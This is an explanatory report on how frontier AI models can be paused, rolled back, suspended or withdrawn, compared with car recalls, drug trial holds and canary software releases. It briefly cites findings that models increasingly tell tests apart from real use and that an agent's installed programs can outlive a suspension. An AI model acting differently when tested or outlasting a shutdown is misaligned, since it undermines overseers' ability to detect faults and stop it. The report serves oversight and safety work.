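# Pausing and Reverting Frontier AI Models: Checkpoints, Staged Release, Triggers and Shutdown Authority

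## What it means to pause or revert an AI model

Pausing an AI model means temporarily stopping its training, testing, internal use or release. Reverting it means replacing it with an earlier version. Both mainly concern frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. They involve the companies that build these models and governments that want the power to order a stop. A developer can stop several different things, and stopping one usually leaves the others running, although politicians often speak of a "kill switch" as if there were a single control.

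### How developers train and save a model

A language model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model huge quantities of text and other material and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

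*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one such sequence in unusual detail. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen material. It used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies, for fields such as search and scientific reasoning, in settings that included sandboxes (walled-off computing environments) and simulated users. It merged these into one model and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Each stage started from the saved weights from the previous stage. Such a saved copy is called a checkpoint, and the team published 68 for this model.

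A company can put an old version of a model back into service from a checkpoint that holds only the weights, but to pause a training run and later resume it exactly, it needs a checkpoint of the run's full state. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights alone at two bytes per parameter in the usual training set-up. The full state takes 14, because it also includes a more precise copy of the weights and the running statistics of the algorithm that adjusts them. The K2 Team's largest model has 379 billion parameters, so its weights fill 758 gigabytes and a full training state would fill about 5.3 terabytes.

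Resuming a training run is technically routine. Han and colleagues cite Meta's record from training Llama 3, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Of those interruptions, 419 were unexpected. Developers save periodic checkpoints so that a run can resume after each interruption, and a pause for safety can use the same checkpoints.

Reverting to an earlier checkpoint means repeating more of the training. Each stage starts from the last, so a fault that enters in pretraining can pass into everything that follows. If the K2 Team found a fault from post-training, they could return to the checkpoint before it and repeat 13.3 days of training. For a fault from pretraining, they would have to repeat the stage that used most of the computing.

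### Where a model runs

A developer can keep a model's weights on servers it controls and let users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests. Users receive answers but never hold the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says this arrangement allows the host to monitor and limit use, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. In an open-weight release, by contrast, anyone may download the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

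AI companies also use their own models internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards. Some comply with any request, and some can read the company's private code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) rests on the expectation that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. Some may never be released, because a company can use a model internally for its whole life without offering it to the public (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). The release date is therefore a poor guide to when a model starts to have effects.

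### Five ways to stop a model

Pausing training leaves the weights at the last checkpoint. If the run is at the reinforcement-learning stage, the pause also halts whatever the model was doing in its practice environments. It does not affect models that the company has already trained, so customers can keep using existing models and staff can still run earlier checkpoints of the paused one. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore separate the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict post-training and inference, the running of a finished model. They argue that measures aimed at training become much less relevant once a dangerous model exists.

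A company that holds a release keeps the model from outside users. Training, testing and internal deployment can continue, so the model may already be writing the company's code. Holding a release protects the public from direct misuse of the model, but the company also loses the warnings that outside use would provide. Kwon and Casper observe that external use generates user reports, researchers' analyses and press coverage, while internal use does not.

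Suspension cuts off access to a model already in use, for everyone or for some users, while the developer keeps the weights. An AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps) stops when its requests to the server fail, but any program it has already installed on another machine keeps running. Suspension also immediately disables products that customers have built on the model, and *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) warns that in certain industries this could cause deaths. The paper recommends that developers also prepare milder measures, such as capping the number of requests or limiting the tools a model may use.

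A rollback keeps a service running but returns it to an earlier version. The term is familiar from ordinary computing. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that engineers rolled back changes to code or configuration in 15.2% of the incidents. Replacing the weights behind an API is similar, but it changes only future answers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a recovery procedure that developers test in advance. Developers may need to restore an agent's stored memory and correct changes to outside systems separately, and some effects cannot be reversed. A rollback also does not delete the newer version, which staff may continue to use.

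Withdrawal ends access with no plan to restore it. At first it looks the same as a suspension to customers, because the difference is in what the company intends. Withdrawal also leaves the weights intact. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying them as a separate step, decommissioning, and a company that skips it can keep using the model internally or bring it back later.

In everyday speech, "pause" may refer to any of the first three of these acts. When a company announces that it has "paused" a model, the public therefore learns little until the company says whether it has stopped training, release, customer access or use by its own staff.

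### What a reversal needs

A rollback requires a safe earlier version of the model. People also have to detect the fault, decide to act, carry out the decision, and check that the fault is gone.

Problems often have to be detected after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict its performance in real use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. O'Brien and colleagues add that outsiders keep finding ways to extend a released model, for example by connecting it to new tools. A model that seemed harmless at release can therefore become dangerous later, even if its weights have not changed.

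The decision requires shutdown authority, the recognized power of a person or body to order the stop. Whoever holds it faces lost revenue, customers with broken products and competitors who keep selling. A company can settle part of the decision in advance with a preauthorized trigger, a written condition that, when met, requires or permits a stop without a new decision. O'Brien and colleagues see a case for automatic triggers where a failure moves fast, but would keep manual ones for problems that monitoring misses and cases that need careful deliberation.

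Carrying out a decision to pause or revert a model may involve other firms. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), notes that someone other than the developer may have technical control over a given switch. Switches also differ in breadth, from blocking one internet address to disconnecting an entire data centre. The person who gives the order has to know where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure.

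Reverting a model solves the problem only if the earlier version is safe. An older version may have the same fault, if the fault entered before the two versions diverged. It may also be open to the same newly discovered method of misuse, in which case there is no bad update to undo. O'Brien and colleagues say that a company that cannot tell whether reverting would solve the problem may have to pull previous versions as well. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists rollback to "known-safe checkpoints" among the tools that the field could still develop. To know that an old checkpoint is safe, someone has to test it for the new fault, which is possible only after the fault has been discovered.

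Checking the result raises the same problems as detecting the fault, now under pressure from customers who want their service back. The company can repeat the test that exposed the fault, but if the fault is rare, it will need to run the test many times.

### An invented example of delay

The following figures are invented. A model performs 1 million tasks an hour, of which 1 in 100,000 does harm, so it does 10 harmful tasks an hour. The company needs 48 hours to detect the fault, 12 to decide on a rollback and 4 to carry it out. The total is the hourly rate of harm multiplied by the sum of the three delays:

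10 × (48 + 12 + 4) = 640 harmful tasks.

| Change | Hours until the rollback is complete | Harmful tasks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 640 | – |
| Instant execution | 60 | 600 | 40 |
| Instant decision | 52 | 520 | 120 |
| Detection time halved | 40 | 400 | 240 |

In this example, a perfect switch saves the least, and halving the detection time saves six times as much. This ranking depends on the invented delays. If every user noticed a fault within a minute, the decision would be the longest wait. But we should expect rare faults to take longer to detect. Suppose the company's reviewers examine 50,000 randomly chosen tasks a day. If the model performs 24 million tasks a day and 240 of them are harmful, the reviewers can expect to come across one harmful task every two days.

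Confirming the repair takes longer than finding the fault. If the rollback left the rate of harm unchanged, the chance that reviewers would find no harm in *n* randomly chosen tasks would be (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, assuming they recognise harm whenever they see it. This chance falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 300,000, which would take the same reviewers six days. If the earlier version has the same fault, the reviewers would need another two days on average to find it again, and the model would do 480 more harmful tasks in that time.

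### When models help to build models

The example also assumes that harm ends when the faulty version stops, which becomes less certain as developers use their models to build later ones. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because systems used inside a company can write code, analyse experiments and launch training runs that shape what the company sells next. Developers also train models on text generated by models. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, and in distillation, a common technique, developers train one model directly on the outputs of another.

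Deciding which version to go back to also becomes harder. Kwon and Casper note that companies can retrain and recombine internal systems continuously, without the fixed versions that customers demand of a product. In the invented example, a rollback at hour 64 would not affect a successor whose training had begun at hour 30 on the faulty model's output.

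## How cars and medicines are stopped and recalled

In the United States, a car maker can put a new model on sale without the government's approval, and most of the law on dangerous cars concerns faults that appear later. A medicine maker, by contrast, must give the regulator a chance to object before it tests a drug on people, and it needs approval to sell the drug. In both industries, a dangerous product stays in use while people detect the fault, decide what to do and remedy the products already sold.

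### The law on vehicle recalls

In a recall, the maker of a defective product is legally required to notify owners and repair, replace or remove it. The legal basis for vehicle recalls is the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces. NHTSA sets minimum standards for parts such as brakes and seat belts but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, does not approve vehicles before manufacture.

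A manufacturer has to recall vehicles that don't meet one of these standards or that have a safety defect. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners, defines a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. A sticking accelerator is a safety defect, but a broken air conditioner, rust on a body panel and excessive oil consumption are not. Engineers therefore have to work out what a fault can lead to before they know whether the recall law applies.

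The U.S. Code's *Title 49* requires a maker to notify the agency and the owners once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) gives the maker five working days from that determination to file a report, which must include a chronology of the warranty claims, field reports and other events that led to it. Years can therefore pass between the first complaint and the start of the five-day period. In a 1983 case against General Motors, a federal court ruled that a maker cannot avoid the duty to notify by declining to reach a conclusion, but someone then has to prove what the company should have concluded and when.

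NHTSA also looks for defects itself, starting from owners' complaints and makers' data. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. The agency generally resolves investigations within 12 months. If its experts find a defect, they ask the maker for a recall. To order one, the agency must publish an initial decision, hear the maker's arguments and then make a final decision. The maker can challenge the order in federal court, where NHTSA bears the burden of proof.

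Makers start most recalls before the agency becomes involved. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 997 recalls of vehicles, tyres, child seats and other equipment in 2025. The agency influenced only 123 of them, but those covered about half of the recalled items (15.8 million of 31.3 million).

The 1966 Act originally dealt with notification, and Congress added the duty to provide a free remedy in 1974. The maker may choose to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. The remedy is free unless the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the recall. Dealers may not hand over a new car until the defect is fixed, and rental companies must stop renting out affected cars within 24 hours of receiving the notice, or 48 hours if it covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. If a slow recall risks death or serious injury, the government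 can also require the maker, under the U.S. Code, to speed it up by finding more parts or repair shops.

### How many recalled cars makers repair

A recalled car stays with its owner until the owner brings it in for repair. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that federal law does not require individual owners to have the repair done. Dealers may also sell a used car with an unrepaired defect.

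According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), major vehicle makers had repaired 61% of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarterly report, roughly 15 months after the remedy became available. The rate ranged from 52% for recalls begun in 2015 to 69% for those in 2022. The calculation excludes vehicles that the maker reports as exported, stolen or scrapped, and the agency cannot check the makers' figures independently.

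Recalled cars are less likely to be repaired when the remedy is delayed. Makers repaired roughly 80% of vehicles when they offered the final remedy within 60 days, but roughly 50% when owners had to wait a year. Some of this gap probably reflects the type of car, because the huge Takata recalls involved both old cars and scarce parts. Remedies also tend to take longer in large recalls. Between 2021 and 2025, NHTSA found that 79% of vehicle recalls had a remedy within two months, but these covered only 53% of the vehicles.

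Older recalled cars are less likely to be repaired because they change hands and seldom return to the original dealer. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) puts the repair rate for vehicles up to three years old at around 87%. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. Makers must notify owners by first-class mail, but one maker found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not be receiving its notices. Door-to-door canvassers in a pilot study found that nearly half of the owner registration information was wrong.

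### General Motors and the ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began a recall that grew to 2.6 million small cars worldwide, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion. The ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a jolt could move it out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

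GM had evidence of the fault from the start. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom the company hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that an engineer had approved the switch in 2002 although it did not meet GM's specification. By 2005, drivers and journalists were complaining of stalling engines. GM treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers and sent dealers a bulletin instead of recalling the cars. Its engineers had not realized that the airbags could be disabled when the switch moved.

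In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch but left the part number unchanged. Investigators later could not explain why newer cars had fewer problems, because the records showed the same part. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a crash took old and new switches apart and found the difference. NHTSA had also missed the pattern. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating airbag failures in these cars, but the agency declined.

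Much of the delay therefore came from a failure to understand the fault, and the last part came from a failure to act. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that some of its staff knew by about the spring of 2012 that the switch could stop the airbags from working. GM told the regulator, NHTSA, about 20 months later, although the deadline was five working days. NHTSA fined GM $35 million in 2014, the legal maximum at the time.

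### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that used ammonium nitrate, an explosive compound. After years of heat and humidity, the propellant could burn too fast and burst the inflator's metal casing, throwing fragments at the driver. The US Government Accountability Office counted 27 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the United States by September 2023. By then, the recall had grown to 67 million airbags in cars from 19 makers.

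A Takata airbag inflator burst in a Honda in Alabama in 2004, and Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in November 2008. The first known American death followed in May 2009. For several years Takata attributed the failures to mistakes at particular factories, so each recall covered only cars with parts from those production runs. Takata had also given car makers false test results, and it pleaded guilty to fraud over them in 2017. It did not agree to declare nearly 34 million inflators defective until May 2015, more than ten years after the Alabama burst.

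Repairing the cars then took years more because no one could make replacement inflators quickly enough. In November 2015 NHTSA ordered carmakers to follow a common schedule that prioritized older cars and those in hot, humid regions. The carmakers contacted owners at least monthly by post, telephone, email and social media, offered them loan cars and sent mechanics to their homes. These efforts brought the repair rate to almost 80%.

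Repair rates vary widely around the average. In recalls begun between 2010 and 2022, Mercedes-Benz had repaired 12.2% of its Takata cars by the fifth quarterly report, compared with 70.2% of the cars in its other recalls, according to NHTSA. Across all Takata recalls, the unrepaired cars had an average model year of 2007. In some older groups, makers could not reach up to 30% of the vehicles because the vehicles had left the country, no longer ran, or had disappeared from the records.

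### Tesla and repairs by software

A maker can repair some defects by sending new software to the car wirelessly. The law still requires the maker to file a report, notify owners and provide the remedy free, but the owner doesn't have to visit a dealer and the maker needs no spare parts.

Tesla accounts for much of the growth in software recalls. In 2021, NHTSA counted 11,728 Tesla vehicles in recalls remedied wholly or partly by software. The count rose to about 5.1 million in 2024, then fell to about 679,000 in 2025. The 2024 total includes many cars more than once, because 4.7 million of it came from three recalls that each covered much of Tesla's American fleet. The largest was for warning lights whose lettering was too small. According to Auto Remarketing's *Recalls down in 2024, but unrepaired vehicles remain a major issue*, software could fix all of Tesla's recalls that year.

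Even when a recall needs only a software update, most of the delay may remain, as Tesla's Autopilot recall in December 2023 shows. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. Twenty-eight months later, Tesla agreed to recall 2,031,220 cars, though it did not accept the agency's analysis. Tesla planned to begin the update, which added warnings and checks on the driver, on or shortly after the day it filed the recall.

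Tesla had delivered the software update quickly, but in April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation to find out whether it was an adequate remedy. Cars with the new software had been in further crashes. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

### Cruise and the loss of its permits

Cruise, a GM subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Besides following federal rules, it needed permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test and operate driverless cars, and another from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV could immediately suspend the permits it issued if it found an unreasonable risk to the public.

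On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the department, Cruise did not disclose the second movement, and officials learned of it from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The department received the footage on 13 October and suspended the permits on 24 October, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company.

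Officials spent 11 of the 22 days between the crash and the suspension obtaining the footage, and the other 11 reaching a decision. The order took effect immediately. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide, and on 7 November it filed a recall of 950 cars to correct the software. Cruise ran the whole fleet itself, so it did not have to search for owners. NHTSA lists four companies that recalled automated driving systems between 2022 and 2025: Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox.

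### Stopping a drug trial

In the United States, a company normally tests a new drug in three phases before asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve it. According to the FDA, Phase 1 mainly examines safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for side effects and signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 tests whether the drug works, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients. Phase 4 follows approval, when far more people take the drug.

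Trials of this size can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures 1 in 10,000 people, and 3,000 people take it in a trial, the chance of seeing even one injury is about 26%. Harms that are also common without the drug, such as heart attacks, are hard to notice because a doctor who sees one heart attack cannot tell whether the drug caused it, so researchers need a comparison group.

Before Phase 1, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and its plan. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that has started. The FDA can impose a hold if volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators lack the right qualifications, or if the sponsor has supplied too little information to judge the risk. In Phases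 2 and 3, it can also stop a trial whose design clearly cannot answer its research question.

The FDA can put a trial on hold by telephone. The sponsor may then recruit no new patients, and must take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. The agency must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the sponsor has replied to all of them, the agency has another 30 days to answer. The trial stays on hold until the FDA agrees it may resume. A partial hold restricts only some of the work, such as one dose.

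This power lets the regulator stop a trial before proving that the drug causes harm. The sponsor has to supply the missing evidence, and until then patients receive no further doses without permission. Stopping the trial hurts the sponsor and, if the drug works, patients who have to wait longer for it.

### TGN1412 and dosing one volunteer first

A hold cannot help volunteers who have already received a dangerous dose. On 13 March 2006, doctors at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London gave TGN1412 to humans for the first time. The German company TeGenero had designed this antibody to activate certain immune cells, in the hope of treating leukaemia and arthritis. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of the amount monkeys had tolerated.

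The staff began a new infusion about every ten minutes. The first man fell ill about an hour after his infusion, when the staff had already treated most or all of the others. All six men who received the drug developed a violent immune reaction within 90 minutes of their dose, and their organs began to fail. They all survived after intensive care.

A British government expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended in December 2006 that investigators leave enough time between volunteers to observe and treat a reaction. In 2007, European guidance adopted this approach, which researchers now call sentinel dosing. One person receives the new drug first, often alongside one who receives a placebo, and the others wait. With a 24-hour wait, the London trial would have injured one man instead of six. Sentinel dosing does little to prevent harms that take months to appear.

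### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

In a large trial, usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug. This protects the result from bias, but it also prevents the doctors from comparing the two groups. Sponsors therefore often appoint a data monitoring committee, a small group of independent doctors and statisticians who examine the unblinded results at set times. The committee can recommend stopping the trial because the drug is harmful, because it clearly works, or because the trial can no longer produce a useful result. The sponsor normally makes the final decision. FDA guidance from 2006 recommends such committees mainly for large trials that measure deaths or other serious outcomes.

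A board that checks a trial's data repeatedly as they accumulate is more likely to see an alarming difference by chance. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two treatments that have the same effect. If the board used that threshold at five evenly spaced checks and stopped the trial the first time the difference crossed it, the risk would rise to about 14%. The sponsor and board therefore set a stricter stopping rule before the trial starts.

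A widely used rule, published by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming in 1979, requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early on and less later. Suppose a trial divides patients equally between a drug and a placebo, with a check after every 40 deaths and an end after 200. If the drug has no effect on survival, each death is equally likely to occur in either group. In this trial, the rule is to stop at any check where one group has had at least 30 more deaths than the other.

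| Deaths so far | Smallest imbalance that stops the trial | Chance of so large an imbalance at this check if the drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 to 5 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 80 | 55 to 25 | 0.1% |
| 120 | 75 to 45 | 0.8% |
| 160 | 95 to 65 | 2.2% |
| 200 | 115 to 85 | 4.0% |

Over all five checks, the risk of wrongly finding a difference is about 5%. But the limit also delays stopping the trial when the drug really is dangerous. If the drug doubled the death rate, the board would expect about 53 deaths on the drug and 27 on placebo at the second check, just short of the limit. At the third check it would expect 80 and 40, which is enough to stop. Many boards therefore use a looser limit for harm than for benefit, and accept a greater risk of abandoning a safe drug.

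Boards still need to use judgement alongside the rule. A board may learn of an unexpected side effect for which nobody wrote a limit, or see deaths rise while the illness under study improves. Most boards therefore treat the limits as guidelines. The limits are useful mainly because the sponsor agreed to them before it knew the results.

### Recalling a medicine after approval

Medicine recalls often concern particular batches, such as tablets of the wrong strength or a contaminated injection. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by danger. In Class I, there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. In Class II, any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In Class III, the product is unlikely to harm anyone. The class affects how urgently the company has to trace the product and how widely it warns people.

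The FDA cannot order the recall of an ordinary prescription or over-the-counter drug. It can ask the company to recall the drug, warn the public, or go to court to seize the product or stop its sale. Congress has given the FDA power to order recalls of some other products, including medical devices, food, infant formula, tobacco, and biological products such as vaccines. Since 2018 it has also been able to order recalls of controlled substances, such as opioids.

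Companies usually agree to recall defective batches because refusing risks a public warning and legal action. Conflict is more likely when the drug itself is the problem and a recall would end the business. To withdraw approval against the company's wishes, the FDA must give notice and offer a hearing, and the drug normally stays on sale in the meantime. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval at once if the drug is an imminent hazard to public health. The Secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

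### Vioxx

In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had designed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. Merck tested this by comparing it with naproxen, an established painkiller, in about 8,000 arthritis patients. The results, which reached the FDA in 2000, confirmed the benefit for the stomach but also showed 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking naproxen.

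The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen prevented them. Naproxen does make blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does, but critics doubted that this could account for a fivefold difference. Merck did not run a trial designed to settle the question. The FDA could not dictate the wording of a label at that time, so it negotiated with Merck over a warning until April 2002.

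The answer came from a trial in which Merck was testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. This time it compared the drug with a placebo, in 2,586 patients. Confirmed heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. In September 2004 the independent safety board recommended stopping the trial. Merck told the FDA on 28 September that it would withdraw the drug, and announced this on 30 September.

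David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the increase in risk seen in trials to the number of Americans who had used the drug. The estimate depends on how well those trials represent ordinary users, which partly explains its wide range. Graham told the Senate in November 2004 that 30 to 40% of the people affected had probably died.

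Vioxx was on sale for a little over five years, and for about four of them Merck and the FDA had the results of the naproxen trial. Those four years count as slow detection or a slow decision depending on how much the results proved. They gave Merck a strong reason to investigate the cause but did not establish it. Merck withdrew the drug within days once the placebo trial had settled the matter. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order new safety studies and changes to labels.

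### Makena

Makena was an injection intended to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 under accelerated approval, which allows a drug on the market based on an indirect measure of benefit and requires the company to confirm the benefit in a further trial. In the first trial, of 463 women who had previously given birth early, 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The FDA accepted this as a sign that the drug would probably improve babies' health.

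The second trial involved about 1,700 women, and its results came in March 2019. Eleven per cent of the women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and their babies were no healthier. The maker argued that many participants lived outside the United States and had a lower risk than the women in the first trial, so the drug might still help those at highest risk. FDA scientists looked in the data for a high-risk group that the drug had helped and did not find one.

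An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company, by then owned by Covis Pharma, refused and asked for a hearing. The agency held it two years later, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. In March 2023, Covis offered to withdraw the drug if it could first wind down sales. The FDA rejected that plan and withdrew approval on 6 April 2023.

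The harm from Makena is harder to estimate than the harm from Vioxx, because Makena did not clearly cause a common and deadly illness. But women who took it faced risks such as blood clots and depression for a benefit that the larger second trial failed to find, and they and their insurers paid for the drug. That trial's result came eight years after approval, mostly because the trial recruited slowly, and the decision to withdraw the drug took another four years. In December 2022, while the Makena case was still pending, Congress gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs with accelerated approval.

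The withdrawal took effect on the day of the decision, and shipping the drug between states became illegal. The FDA acknowledged that pharmacies and clinics still held stock the company had distributed.

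## How software is released in stages and rolled back

A company that runs software on its own servers can often replace a faulty version within minutes, without a physical recall. Google's engineers describe how they do this in their books on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. They concentrate on releases because changes cause most outages, roughly 70% according to Thurgood (2018) in *Example Error Budget Policy*.

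### Keeping a version to go back to

Google's programmers keep their code in a shared repository, where each state of the code has a revision number. To make a release, an automated system takes the code at one revision, builds it into a working program and tests it. Google's *Release Engineering* requires that two people who build the same revision on different machines get identical results, so the system fixes the versions of the tools it uses. The system gives the package a digital signature and a unique hash, a short identifier computed from the contents. Labels such as "canary" and "production" show which stage each package is at.

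Engineers can then roll back by reinstalling an earlier package. They also need the settings that went with it, because a changed setting can break a program even if its code hasn't changed. Google therefore stores settings in the repository too, and some teams package them so that they can restore a program and its settings together. When releases are small and frequent, engineers lose fewer good changes by going back one version. OpenAI relied on a stored earlier version when it rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

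### Canary releases

A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the new version and the rest, the control group, to the old one. The name comes from the canaries miners carried to detect poisonous gas. In the typical sequence that Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes, engineers install the new version on a few machines in one data centre and watch it for a set time. If it works, they install it on every machine in that data centre, watch again, and then install it worldwide. For sensitive systems, they may spread the stages over several days and different regions.

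Google's *Canarying Releases* uses the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If the company sends 5% of requests to that version, 1% of all requests fail (20% of 5%), compared with 20% if it released the version to everyone at once. That small rise is easy to miss in the total, so engineers have to count each version's failures separately.

They also have to compare the two versions over the same period. If a company replaces the old version completely on a Monday and compares the results with Sunday's, it cannot easily tell whether a change came from the release or from the start of the working week. Google recommends using no more than about a dozen measures, starting with ones that users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. With too many measures, or limits that are too strict, good releases set off false alarms, and staff start to ignore the system or turn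 it off.

The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

### How rare a fault a canary can catch

A canary can miss a rare fault for the same reason that a drug trial can miss a rare harm. If each use of a new version fails independently with the same small chance *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* uses is

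1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Failure rate | 10,000 uses | 100,000 uses | 1 million uses | 3 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |

When *p* is small, the chance of missing the fault depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *p*, the expected number of failures. A canary sized to produce one failure on average still misses the fault 37% of the time.

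A single failure in a canary is enough to show a new fault only if the old version never fails in the same way. Suppose the old version fails once in every 1,000 requests and the new one adds one failure in every 10,000. In a canary of 10,000 requests, engineers should expect about 11 failures instead of 10, but chance alone commonly moves that count by about three. With 1 million requests, they should expect about 1,100 instead of 1,000, and chance commonly moves that count by only about 32, so the difference is fairly clear.

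In Google's simple model, engineers need about the same time to detect a fault in a canary as in a full release. This assumption is reasonable for a version that fails 20% of requests, but not for rare faults. A canary with 5% of the traffic takes 20 times as long to reach the same number of uses as a full release, so on average users suffer as many failures before engineers can detect the fault as in a full release. The canary still helps after detection, because failures accumulate at one-twentieth of the rate while people decide what to do.

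### Faults that a larger canary will not catch

The formula assumes that the canary runs under the same conditions as the full release. A program that slowly fills its memory may crash after a week, which a one-day canary would not reveal. An error in handling 29 February stays hidden until that date. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary at a quiet hour is likely to miss them. In all these cases *p* is zero during the canary, and the formula gives zero for any value of *n*.

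The formula also assumes that every failure is detected. If a shop's server sends a page with the wrong price, it still records the delivery as successful, and an error counter likewise doesn't count a language model's wrong answer as an error.

Engineers can run the canary for longer, or include busy hours and different regions. They can also generate artificial traffic, or copy real requests to the new version and discard its answers. Google warns that artificial traffic could cause a billing system to charge real credit cards.

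### Feature flags and parallel environments

A feature flag is a setting that lets engineers turn one part of a program on or off without installing a new version. They release the new code with the flag off, turn it on for 1% to 10% of users, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. If one feature is faulty, they can turn it off and leave the rest of the release in place.

Flags are particularly useful on phones. A company can change its own servers immediately, but a fix to an app reaches users only when they install a new version, which Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* says may take weeks. If the app regularly downloads its settings from the company, engineers can turn off a faulty feature on phones that haven't been updated. Google built similar switches into a website that let children follow Santa Claus on Christmas Eve 2011, in case traffic overwhelmed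 its servers.

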